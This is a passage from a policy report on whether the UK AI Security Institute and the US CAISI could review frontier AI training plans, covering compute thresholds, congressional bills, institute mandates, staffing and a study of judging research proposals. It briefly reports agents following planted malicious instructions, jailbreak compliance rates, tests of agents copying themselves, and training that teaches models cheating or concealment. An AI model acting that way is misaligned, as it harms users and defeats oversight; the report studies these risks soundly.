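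| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | A general framework and summaries about internal use of existing models | Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Close to California's | A general framework | New office in the financial regulator | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and other conditions | Probably nothing specific to the run | Science ministry | None in advance; can order corrections |

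The abandoned American rule would have given officials by far the most warning.

### When the threshold falls behind

All of these laws use training compute as a trigger, and the thresholds can go out of date, as 10<sup>26</sup> already has. If the figures from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish count the same computing as California's law does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not "frontier models" in California. Anthropic would still need a framework if one of its models exceeded the threshold, but it would not have to give the state a release report on the others.

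Design choices can have the same effect. The mixture-of-experts version of the example run, at 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would trigger only the European notice among the rules in the table, though it might be as capable as a conventional model trained with several times as much compute.

Lawmakers foresaw some of this. The Commission can change the European threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a model below it because of the model's abilities or number of users. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. South Korea can change its threshold by decree. The European approach looks best for a fast-moving field, although designating a model for its abilities comes too late for a review before training.

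A second objection would remain after any update. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a single model is a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. It does not consider regulating uses an easy alternative, because compliance costs can deter customers and so still burden developers.

Lawmakers could regulate the company instead. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, ArcaMax reported. A revenue threshold is simple to check, and a company can't avoid it by splitting a run in two. But it can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, was valued at about $32 billion in 2025 without having released a product. A threshold based on research spending would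 cover such a company.

Compute still has an advantage for prospective review because a company knows the figure before training, while benchmark scores and user numbers come afterwards. A sensible law could use a low compute threshold, or research spending, to decide who has to file a plan, and let whoever reads the plan judge the danger. Setting the threshold too low would then create some unnecessary paperwork, while setting it too high would miss models that matter.

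### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI under consideration in Washington. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ a lot in how early the government would get involved.

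The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and weakest of these measures. It began as part of the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks after that draft, on 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the part separately with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Its number is H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the original version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports.

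Trahan has since revised it. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check the companies' work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, but that competing verifiers could if they were accountable for real-world outcomes. A verifier could in principle read a training plan, but without a binding standard it could only check the plan against the company's own promises.

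The parent draft would have barred state laws specifically about AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. During that time, California could not have responded to weak federal rules by asking for training plans itself. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, objected that the draft did too little to justify overriding the states.

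Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, is much tougher. It would set up full licensing, so a company could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023.

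The bill's licence applies to release, although Schiff presents the bill as putting guardrails on "frontier development". The company could carry out the example run without asking anyone and would need approval only to launch the resulting model. But few companies would spend $166 million on chips for a model they might not be allowed to sell, so many would probably ask the regulator for its views beforehand. This informal advice could become a kind of plan review, though not for a company that meant to keep the model for its own use. Under this bill too, independent organisations would do the checking, and the new regulator would oversee them.

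The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that clearly reaches training. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers among the planned provisions. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. That alone would make the first compulsory check happen weeks or months earlier.

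Its most important clause covers what Hashim and colleagues call "pacing". CAISI could require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and to keep to those limits. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Computing power is the most obvious input. Suppose CAISI limited a company to doubling its training compute from one model to the next, and the last model took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The limit would be 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and CAISI could tell from the plan, before training began, that the example run would exceed it. A limit on capability growth would be harder to apply in advance because it depends on a forecast, so CAISI would probably have to enforce it at checkpoints.

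Under the draft, CAISI would set or accept a limit, which is a bit different from approving a plan. A company that stayed within the limit could presumably start its run without further permission. A run could also respect every limit on computing and still have badly designed reinforcement learning environments. But the draft would give CAISI a legal reason to ask about training before it happened, which none of its agreements clearly does.

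The emergency power has limited relevance to reviewing training plans. Jacobs's office describes it as targeted authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and an untrained model can hardly meet that description. Maloy also addressed release rather than training, talking about companies showing "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use".

| Bill | Does it reach training? | Who would judge | Main power |
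|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Only through company frameworks and audits | Independent verifiers, under a new Commerce regulator | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Indirectly, because release needs approval | Independent verifiers, under a new Commerce regulator | Refuse a licence for release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, through limits on capability growth and development inputs | Government evaluators and CAISI, with the commerce secretary | Set limits, block release, halt in an emergency |

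CAISI's role is clearest in the SAFE draft. The other two rely on outside verifiers, and unless Congress made CAISI the new regulator, it could end up advising a sister agency with the regulatory authority. That would repeat the 2024 arrangement, under which the planned reports were to go to export-control officials.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). To prevent superintelligence from being built, the ban would have to apply during training, and officials would need a way to tell in advance which runs could produce it.

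The other proposal, a bill on mandatory reviews, reached the Senate floor. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz objected. The failure is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

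Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats, who sponsor most of the bills, will then control Congress, but a president who has opposed compulsory licensing could veto any bill they pass. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in early 2027, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so a company that finished a new model every two months would train about nine more before CAISI could limit one.

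## Promotion and security: the institutes' mandates since the 2025 renamings

An institute that also had to help the AI industry grow would be badly placed to review training plans, even with good access and strong legal powers. Delaying a run costs the company money and may let a rival catch up, and officials responsible for growth would hear about both within weeks, but if the delay prevented an accident, nobody would know. Even honest officials might therefore ask for slightly more proof of danger than a neutral reviewer would, and capability forecasts are so uncertain that they would rarely get it.

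AISI and CAISI both got new names and instructions in 2025. British ministers shifted AISI's focus towards security and crime, while the Trump administration gave CAISI several jobs that amount to promoting American AI.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The usual cautionary example of combining the two jobs is the US Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law required it to encourage private companies to build nuclear reactors, and also to license those reactors and protect the public. A company needed a construction permit before building a reactor and an operating licence before starting it up, so the commission reviewed plans in advance, much as an AI institute might.

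In 1956 a group led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's safety committee advised that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission granted the construction permit anyway, on the understanding that the company would settle the open questions before asking to operate the reactor. It also initially kept the committee's report from the public. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, the momentum would be on its side. Part of the fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was injured.

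The commission's research had a similar problem. In small-scale tests in 1970, emergency cooling water failed to reach a mock reactor core. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted its rules on emergency cooling. Meanwhile, the commission's managers had been moving money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the new breeder reactors they wanted built.

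Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over research and promotion. The NRC had no formal instructions to get reactors built. But most of the old commission's regulatory staff moved to the NRC, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude persisted there.

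The split also did nothing to reduce ordinary pressure from industry. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection, then let it run until February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money. Others make the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in the industry's growth has little reason to approve anything. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

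AISI and CAISI have a milder conflict than the Atomic Energy Commission had, because they don't license or subsidise AI. Reviewing a training plan would still closely resemble reviewing Fermi 1, because a reviewer with too little evidence to judge a model in advance would be tempted to approve the run and rely on tests at the end. By then the company in the earlier example would have spent about $166 million on chips, and Douglas's point about momentum would apply.

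### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists.

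The 2023 mandate was broader. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned tests in four areas: dangerous misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, where people can no longer effectively constrain a system. Harm to society included biased outputs and effects on democracy. The department also suggested that AISI might develop ways to search training data for bias and to let more people contribute to core development decisions. Both would have helped someone review a training plan.

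Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is only partly true, because the 2023 list put misuse first but also included bias. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge.

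Loss of control remained a concern after the change, though a less prominent one. The February press release did not list it among AISI's concerns, but ten days later Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this possibility. He had also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether their weights are open or closed.

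The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced a government deal with Anthropic. Under the deal, officials and the company would look for ways to use AI in public services, and Amodei said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies. Kyle was therefore responsible for the institute that tested Anthropic's models while seeking the company as a partner for growth. The two aims overlapped to some extent from the beginning, since the 2023 paper presented safety as a way to increase adoption. The move to the Cabinet Office in 2026 did not separate them, because the officials who promote AI across the public sector moved there too.

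### The American centre gets a promotional job

The US institute kept its old name until June 2025. Its 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. The institute had also helped found an international network of similar institutes.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and said "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025) of Harvard Kennedy School called this language somewhat contradictory and saw the emphasis shifting from safety to secure innovation.

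Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. This is practical, since a company can deal with one technically competent office instead of several. But the arrangement only works while companies want to deal with CAISI. If CAISI reviewed training plans, its staff would have to weigh every objection against the risk that the company would not send its next model.

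He also gave CAISI two international tasks. It assesses rival countries' AI systems, including how widely people use them and whether they contain backdoors or other hidden malicious behaviour. It also represents American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If AISI or the EU's AI Office demanded an American company's training plan, CAISI could end up opposing the type of review it might one day carry out at home.

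In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and other agencies. It also asked CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results. The plan was mainly about winning the AI race, but it also called for research on how AI systems work internally and how people can control them, with CAISI helping the defence research agency DARPA.

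| | Before 2025 | After the renamings |
|---|---|---|
| Risks AISI covers | Misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, with risks from models themselves kept in view |
| AISI and bias | Among the planned tests | Excluded, along with freedom of speech |
| Risks CAISI covers | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
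| CAISI and foreign models | Not a stated priority | Measure their abilities and look for backdoors and propaganda |
| CAISI and foreign rules | Build shared methods with other institutes | Resist rules that burden American companies |

### What the institutes tested and published

In late 2024, before the renamings, the two institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered the models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

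AISI's later work was wider than its security label suggests. In April 2025, two months after the change, it published RepliBench, which tests whether an AI agent could copy itself without help, for instance by obtaining money and computing power. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with about £15 million. Anthropic was among the backers, which is slightly awkward because AISI tests its models. AISI researchers also co-wrote a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, which *Science* published in December 2025.

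AISI now lists alignment, control, autonomy and human influence among its research areas. Human influence covers the use of AI to influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, which overlaps a lot with the 2023 plans on manipulation and democracy. Bias seems to be the main subject it dropped.

CAISI's public work changed more. Its best-known reports after the renaming were about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on a DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These findings are useful to anyone choosing a model, but they are also the ones that an office ordered to help American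 AI win would most like to publish, so it matters that the public could see much less of CAISI's work on American models.

That work continued and accounts for at least some of the 40-odd evaluations NIST had counted by May 2026. The old institute's taskforce on testing AI for national security, started in 2024, also kept growing under the new name, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It includes experts from the defence and energy departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, among others.

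Evidence of CAISI's work on loss of control is harder to find. Lutnick did not mention the subject in his instructions. The closest he came was telling CAISI to search for covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. Testers would need much the same methods to find hidden behaviour in an American model, so CAISI probably has relevant skills. But its mandate gives it a weaker reason to use them on models from the companies that might show it their training plans.

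### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on AI and cybersecurity, the Wall Street Journal first reported that the White House had restricted CAISI. Amrith Ramkumar's article, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", relied on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary of it, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials including national cyber director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

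The officials worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. This is a fair reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed report on what a model can attack might help an attacker. But it doesn't explain why CAISI would have to stop publishing altogether. According to Gizmodo, some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so competition between offices may have played a part.

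Ted Budd (2026), a senator from the president's party, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. He agreed that the NSA should have a role, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research wherever possible. His best examples were its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The halt had therefore also stopped, at least in public, the work that served American competitiveness.

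The pause continued after the official reason for it had ended. The voluntary tests under the order were ready by early August, but ABC News reported in November that CAISI was still not publishing its research. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to give key documents about those tests to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September after a freedom of information lawsuit.

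CAISI's leadership was unstable throughout this period. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was its director for four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the White House's decision to remove him partly to its dislike of Anthropic. ABC News wrote that the director was fired, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI altogether. Chris Fall took over and left after three months. CyberScoop could not say why he left, and SC Media reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in.

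The White House was gaining influence at the same time. As Reuters relayed in October, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. The three officials due to move to the White House would report directly to the two men. Some critics fear that this will politicise the centre's findings or soften them to suit the industry. ABC News also found people who think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

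### Who decided in June

The Commerce Department imposed the June restrictions on Anthropic's models even though its secretary had promised to free innovators from limits. So a department that promotes an industry can sometimes restrict it when growth conflicts with safety.

But CAISI's testers had little to do with the decision. According to Transformer, they seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and someone had reportedly briefed Fall on its abilities. The outcome depended more on a contest among people with influence over the president. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Another official kept pushing for terms that suited the industry. CAISI played just as small a part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

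If officials handled a training plan this way, the company could gain more by lobbying Bessent than by answering a technical question from CAISI. AISI's staff have closer links to senior government figures. According to Transformer, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director from September 2025 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Those links could help AISI get a warning heard, but they depend on who is in office.

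### Did security save the institutes or narrow them?

The first argument for the renamings is that the US institute might otherwise have fared worse. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported fears that job cuts at NIST would cripple or eliminate the institute. Four months later it had a new name, but it kept much of its old work and had a Commerce secretary willing to defend it. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the core mission with support from both parties. By May 2026 Axios was describing CAISI's new testing agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails.

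No one can know whether the institute would have survived as the AI Safety Institute, but that name would surely have made it an easier target. The security framing also gave CAISI a good reason to work with people who have classified knowledge of weapons and hacking.

Critics of the British change worried more about the quality and independence of the institute's evaluations than about its survival. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluations that industry partnerships could not influence. AISI's work since then has not been superficial, as its tests of OpenAI's Astra showed, but it still depends on the companies for access, so her concern about industry influence still applies.

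For Britain, the evidence mostly favours the defenders of the change. AISI dropped its work on bias, kept its work on loss of control and added crime. In the United States, CAISI also continued testing, but its new mandate focused its public work on foreign rivals and gave it a duty to defend American companies abroad. The worst damage came in 2026, when officials justified keeping CAISI's findings secret on security grounds, the same grounds that had helped CAISI survive.

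Congress could reduce the conflict by moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered putting it in the energy, war or state department. The Department of Energy has relevant scientists, but it would be a strange choice because it inherited the promotional half of the Atomic Energy Commission and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law, making it harder for a president to abolish, and order a study of where in government it should sit. The nuclear example suggests, however, that moving CAISI wouldn't remove industry pressure.

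### What each mandate would lead a reviewer to examine

AISI and CAISI would probably read the same training plan quite differently. These are the likely differences, judging by their instructions and recent work:

| Plan item | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and computing power | As a clue to the model's abilities | The same, and as a measure of the American lead |
| Data | Filtering of weapons knowledge and abuse images, but not bias | Filtering of weapons knowledge; tampering by foreign states |
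| Training methods | Rewards that could teach cheating or concealment | Mainly methods with a clear link to a security risk |
| Forecast capabilities | Weapons, hacking, crime, autonomy and manipulation | Weapons and hacking |
| Security of the weights | Theft by criminals or states | The same, with more attention to China |
| Tests at checkpoints | A broad set, including signs that a model is hiding abilities | Weapons and cyber tests, some of them classified |
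| Stopping conditions | Whether they cover loss of control | Whether they cover security risks, and what a pause would cost |
| Internal deployment | Whether staff can monitor and control the model | Mainly theft and access by outsiders |

Both institutes would take the security of the weights seriously, and it is also the item a reviewer can best judge in advance. They would differ most on training methods, such as the earlier example of a penalty for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning. AISI studies how models conceal what they are doing, and would very likely object to it. A CAISI reviewer might share the worry, but would have to explain how a bad habit in a model that doesn't exist yet counts as a demonstrable risk.

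Neither mandate would lead a reviewer to ask whether the training data would make a model treat some groups unfairly. The British government has other programmes on bias, but the people running them are no more likely than AISI to see a training plan.

AISI may also get a job that suits plan review better than its security mandate does. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office promised more support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how a company developed and tested a system. A reviewer would need the same methods to tell whether a company had followed its plan, whatever risk the plan was meant to control.

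CAISI would have the most trouble reviewing stopping conditions. If a plan called for a two-month pause whenever a checkpoint failed a test, a safety reviewer would want to know whether that was enough time to fix the problem. Because CAISI also has to report on the state of international AI competition, its staff would have an official reason to ask whether the pause was too long.

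## Staff, pay and technical capacity compared with the companies

A reviewer with the right mandate would still need staff who can tell a sound training plan from a bad one. AISI employs many skilled testers, but few of its staff seem to have run the kind of training they would review, and CAISI is probably worse off. At least in Britain, money is a smaller problem than it looks.

### Staff, money and computing power

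AISI said on its website in October 2026 that it had over 100 technical staff. It used the same wording in March, so the real number may be higher. A figure from May 2024 was just over 30 researchers. CAISI's size is less clear. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre in the 2026 fiscal year. If each employee costs $250,000 including overheads, that would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for other expenses. CAISI also borrows experts from other agencies, so its budget somewhat understates the expertise it can draw on. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in all roles at the end of 2025.

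AISI's core funding comes from the government's June 2025 Spending Review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put AISI's share at £240 million of the £2 billion for AI, which Highways Magazine reported covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. AISI would get £60 million a year if its share were spread evenly. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced another £120 million for AISI but gave no period. If that money were spread over the same four years, AISI would get £90 million a year in total.

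Much larger figures from the same Budget can look like AISI's. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported over £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies on 28 October, which includes money to invest in start-ups. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government spoke of £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The security items in Koopman's article come to £479 million, presumably most of that £500 million:

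| Item in the October 2026 Budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a new laboratory | £165 million |
| AISI | £120 million |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Unit for detecting and responding to rogue AI agents | £40 million |
| Cyber security in public services | £24 million |

AISI gets about a quarter of the security funding. The £40 million unit may compete with AISI for staff, since both need people who understand how agents misbehave.

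In August 2026, AISI's *Expression of Interest* for technical recruits offered salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. The top salary combines £74,605 in base pay with a £70,395 technical allowance. The employer's pension contribution, which applies only to base pay, adds about £21,600, bringing the total to roughly £167,000. At $1.30 to the pound, the top salary is about $190,000, close to the 2026 cap of about $197,000 on most US federal salaries. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that stock awards alone at OpenAI averaged around $1.5 million per employee that year. That is roughly eight times AISI's top salary.

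The gap in spending is even wider. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI would spend £90 million in just over three days.

| | AISI | CAISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (October 2026) | Unclear, probably far fewer | About 4,000 in all roles (late 2025) |
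| Money | About £60 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period (October 2026) | Up to $10 million (2026 fiscal year) | $6.7 billion on research and development (first half of 2025) |
| Pay | Up to £145,000 (August 2026) | Up to about $197,000 (2026) | Stock awards averaging $1.5 million, plus salary (2025) |
| Computing power | Priority access to a machine with 5,448 chips (2025) | Unclear | About 1.9 gigawatts (2025) |

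AISI promises recruits "ample compute" without giving a number. The best indication of how much that is is probably Isambard-AI, a government supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and draws about 5 megawatts. Ministers promised AISI priority access to it, but it has many other users. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's computing capacity in 2025 at about 1.9 gigawatts, nearly 400 times Isambard-AI's power draw.

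So AISI could not repeat a frontier training run. If each chip worked at the same speed as in the earlier example, the whole of Isambard-AI would need about 21 months to do 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But a reviewer wouldn't have to repeat the run. An institute could retrain some of the small models behind a company's forecast and check whether it got the same results, provided the company shared its code and data. Training a set of small models like the one Bhagia and colleagues used, with 1% of the example run's computing, would take Isambard-AI just over six days.

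Turnover among AISI's leaders has been high. In June 2026 AISI listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. Beaumont had only replaced Oliver Ilott the previous autumn, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By the end of November, at least three of the four had left those posts. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as AISI's directors. Leung had given up both her full-time jobs, at AISI and as the prime minister's AI adviser, for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving had become an outside adviser.

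CAISI has done no better, losing two directors between April and July. Leadership changes are weak evidence of how long ordinary researchers stay, but they matter more for reviewing plans than for testing. A test may take a week, while the same person ought to follow a plan from its first draft to the finished model.

### Testing a model and judging a plan

A good tester of finished models can write a realistic task, connect the model to the right tools, get it to perform at its best and notice when it has cheated. AISI is very good at this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. CAISI is competent too, and in July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities and found them weaker than those of the leading closed American models.

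Judging a training plan takes experience with large training runs. Suppose a company forecasts its final loss from eight small runs that sit neatly on a curve. A tester with some statistics can check the fit, but someone who has run large training would also ask how many other small runs failed, whether the engineers tuned the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) separately at each size, and what the company will do if the loss suddenly jumps in the fifth week. They would also have a sense of which answers are normal. This is hard to learn from published papers, because the leading companies now reveal very little about how they carry out their largest runs.

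Few of the people AISI has named publicly have that background. Leung led a governance team at OpenAI, and Beaumont came from GCHQ. Irving came closest. *Why I joined AISI* says he had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He was also the last-named author of DeepMind's 2021 paper on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. By the usual rule, pre-training Gopher on 300 billion tokens took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The example run is some 240 times larger, and training methods have changed a lot since 2021. AISI's other technical staff come from industry, universities and non-profits, so some have probably worked on bigger runs.

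AISI's publications are also mostly about finished models. It published about 40 blog posts from February to late October 2026, on subjects such as cyberattacks, sabotage, monitoring and new partnerships. Only the October post on filtering pre-training data is mainly about how to train a model. AISI's study of planted documents involved pre-training, but at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, its largest model would have taken only about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train, roughly one six-thousandth of the example.

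Publications are an imperfect guide to what staff know. Former company employees know the most about large runs, but they usually owe their old employers confidentiality, which limits what they can write. AISI's October guidance on developing frontier AI also suggests that the institute is building expertise in this area.

CAISI shows even fewer signs of it. Its known evaluations all concern trained models. So does a new NIST project, which *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes as using exclusive data to grade models' performance. CAISI could call on the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Their engineers know how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, which would help with the computing part of a plan. They are less likely to know whether a set of reinforcement learning tasks will teach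 a model to cheat.

AISI could try to hire the missing people. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving praises its "deep bench" of talent and encourages potential research directors to get in touch. But AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* listed no open technical roles on 23 November, a month after the Treasury announced the new money. AISI may have been planning its next round of hiring.

Security clearance is another obstacle. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but the highest level of British vetting usually requires at least ten years of recent residence in the UK. Most people who have trained frontier models live in California. In an interview for GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich says that slow and restrictive clearance can stop experts without a long history in Britain from sharing what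 they know in classified settings. Wallich also says that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff.

The need for security clearances should be less of a problem for plan review than for weapons testing. A training plan is a commercial secret rather than a government one, so a reviewer could check the scaling forecast without seeing anything classified. A colleague with clearance could handle the questions about biology or foreign hackers.

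### Can people or models judge research in advance?

If experienced reviewers are scarce, AI models might do some of the reviewing. They can help with arithmetic, searching records and comparing a plan with earlier ones, but there is less reason to trust their judgement of which research is good.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50%.

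With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the best model did little better than chance. Three newer models did not improve on it when Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and Astra scored below it. Bad luck could explain Astra's result unless its score was under about 40%. The rerun is still a reason not to assume that each new generation of models will judge research better, even though the same models are far better at mathematics and programming.

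Even with both proposals in front of them, the human experts would have disagreed with the reference choice almost a quarter of the time. A reviewer of training plans would usually have just one plan and have to decide whether it was good enough, which is probably harder than picking the better of two.

As a rough illustration, suppose companies submit 30 plans in a year, 2 of them are dangerous, and reviewers judge each plan correctly 77% of the time. They would object to one or both of the dangerous plans and to six or seven of the 28 safe ones, so about four in five objections would be mistaken. A majority vote of three reviewers would raise accuracy to about 87% if their errors were independent, but reviewers with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

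Nobody has measured how accurately reviewers judge training plans, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 77%. The TASTE experts judged which research was more promising, which is a matter of taste, while much of a training plan is more concrete, such as the chip bookings or the wording of a stopping rule. The study is most relevant to items that require a prediction, such as whether a new training method will make a model deceptive. For those items, TASTE gives little reason to let either a model or a lone expert veto a run.

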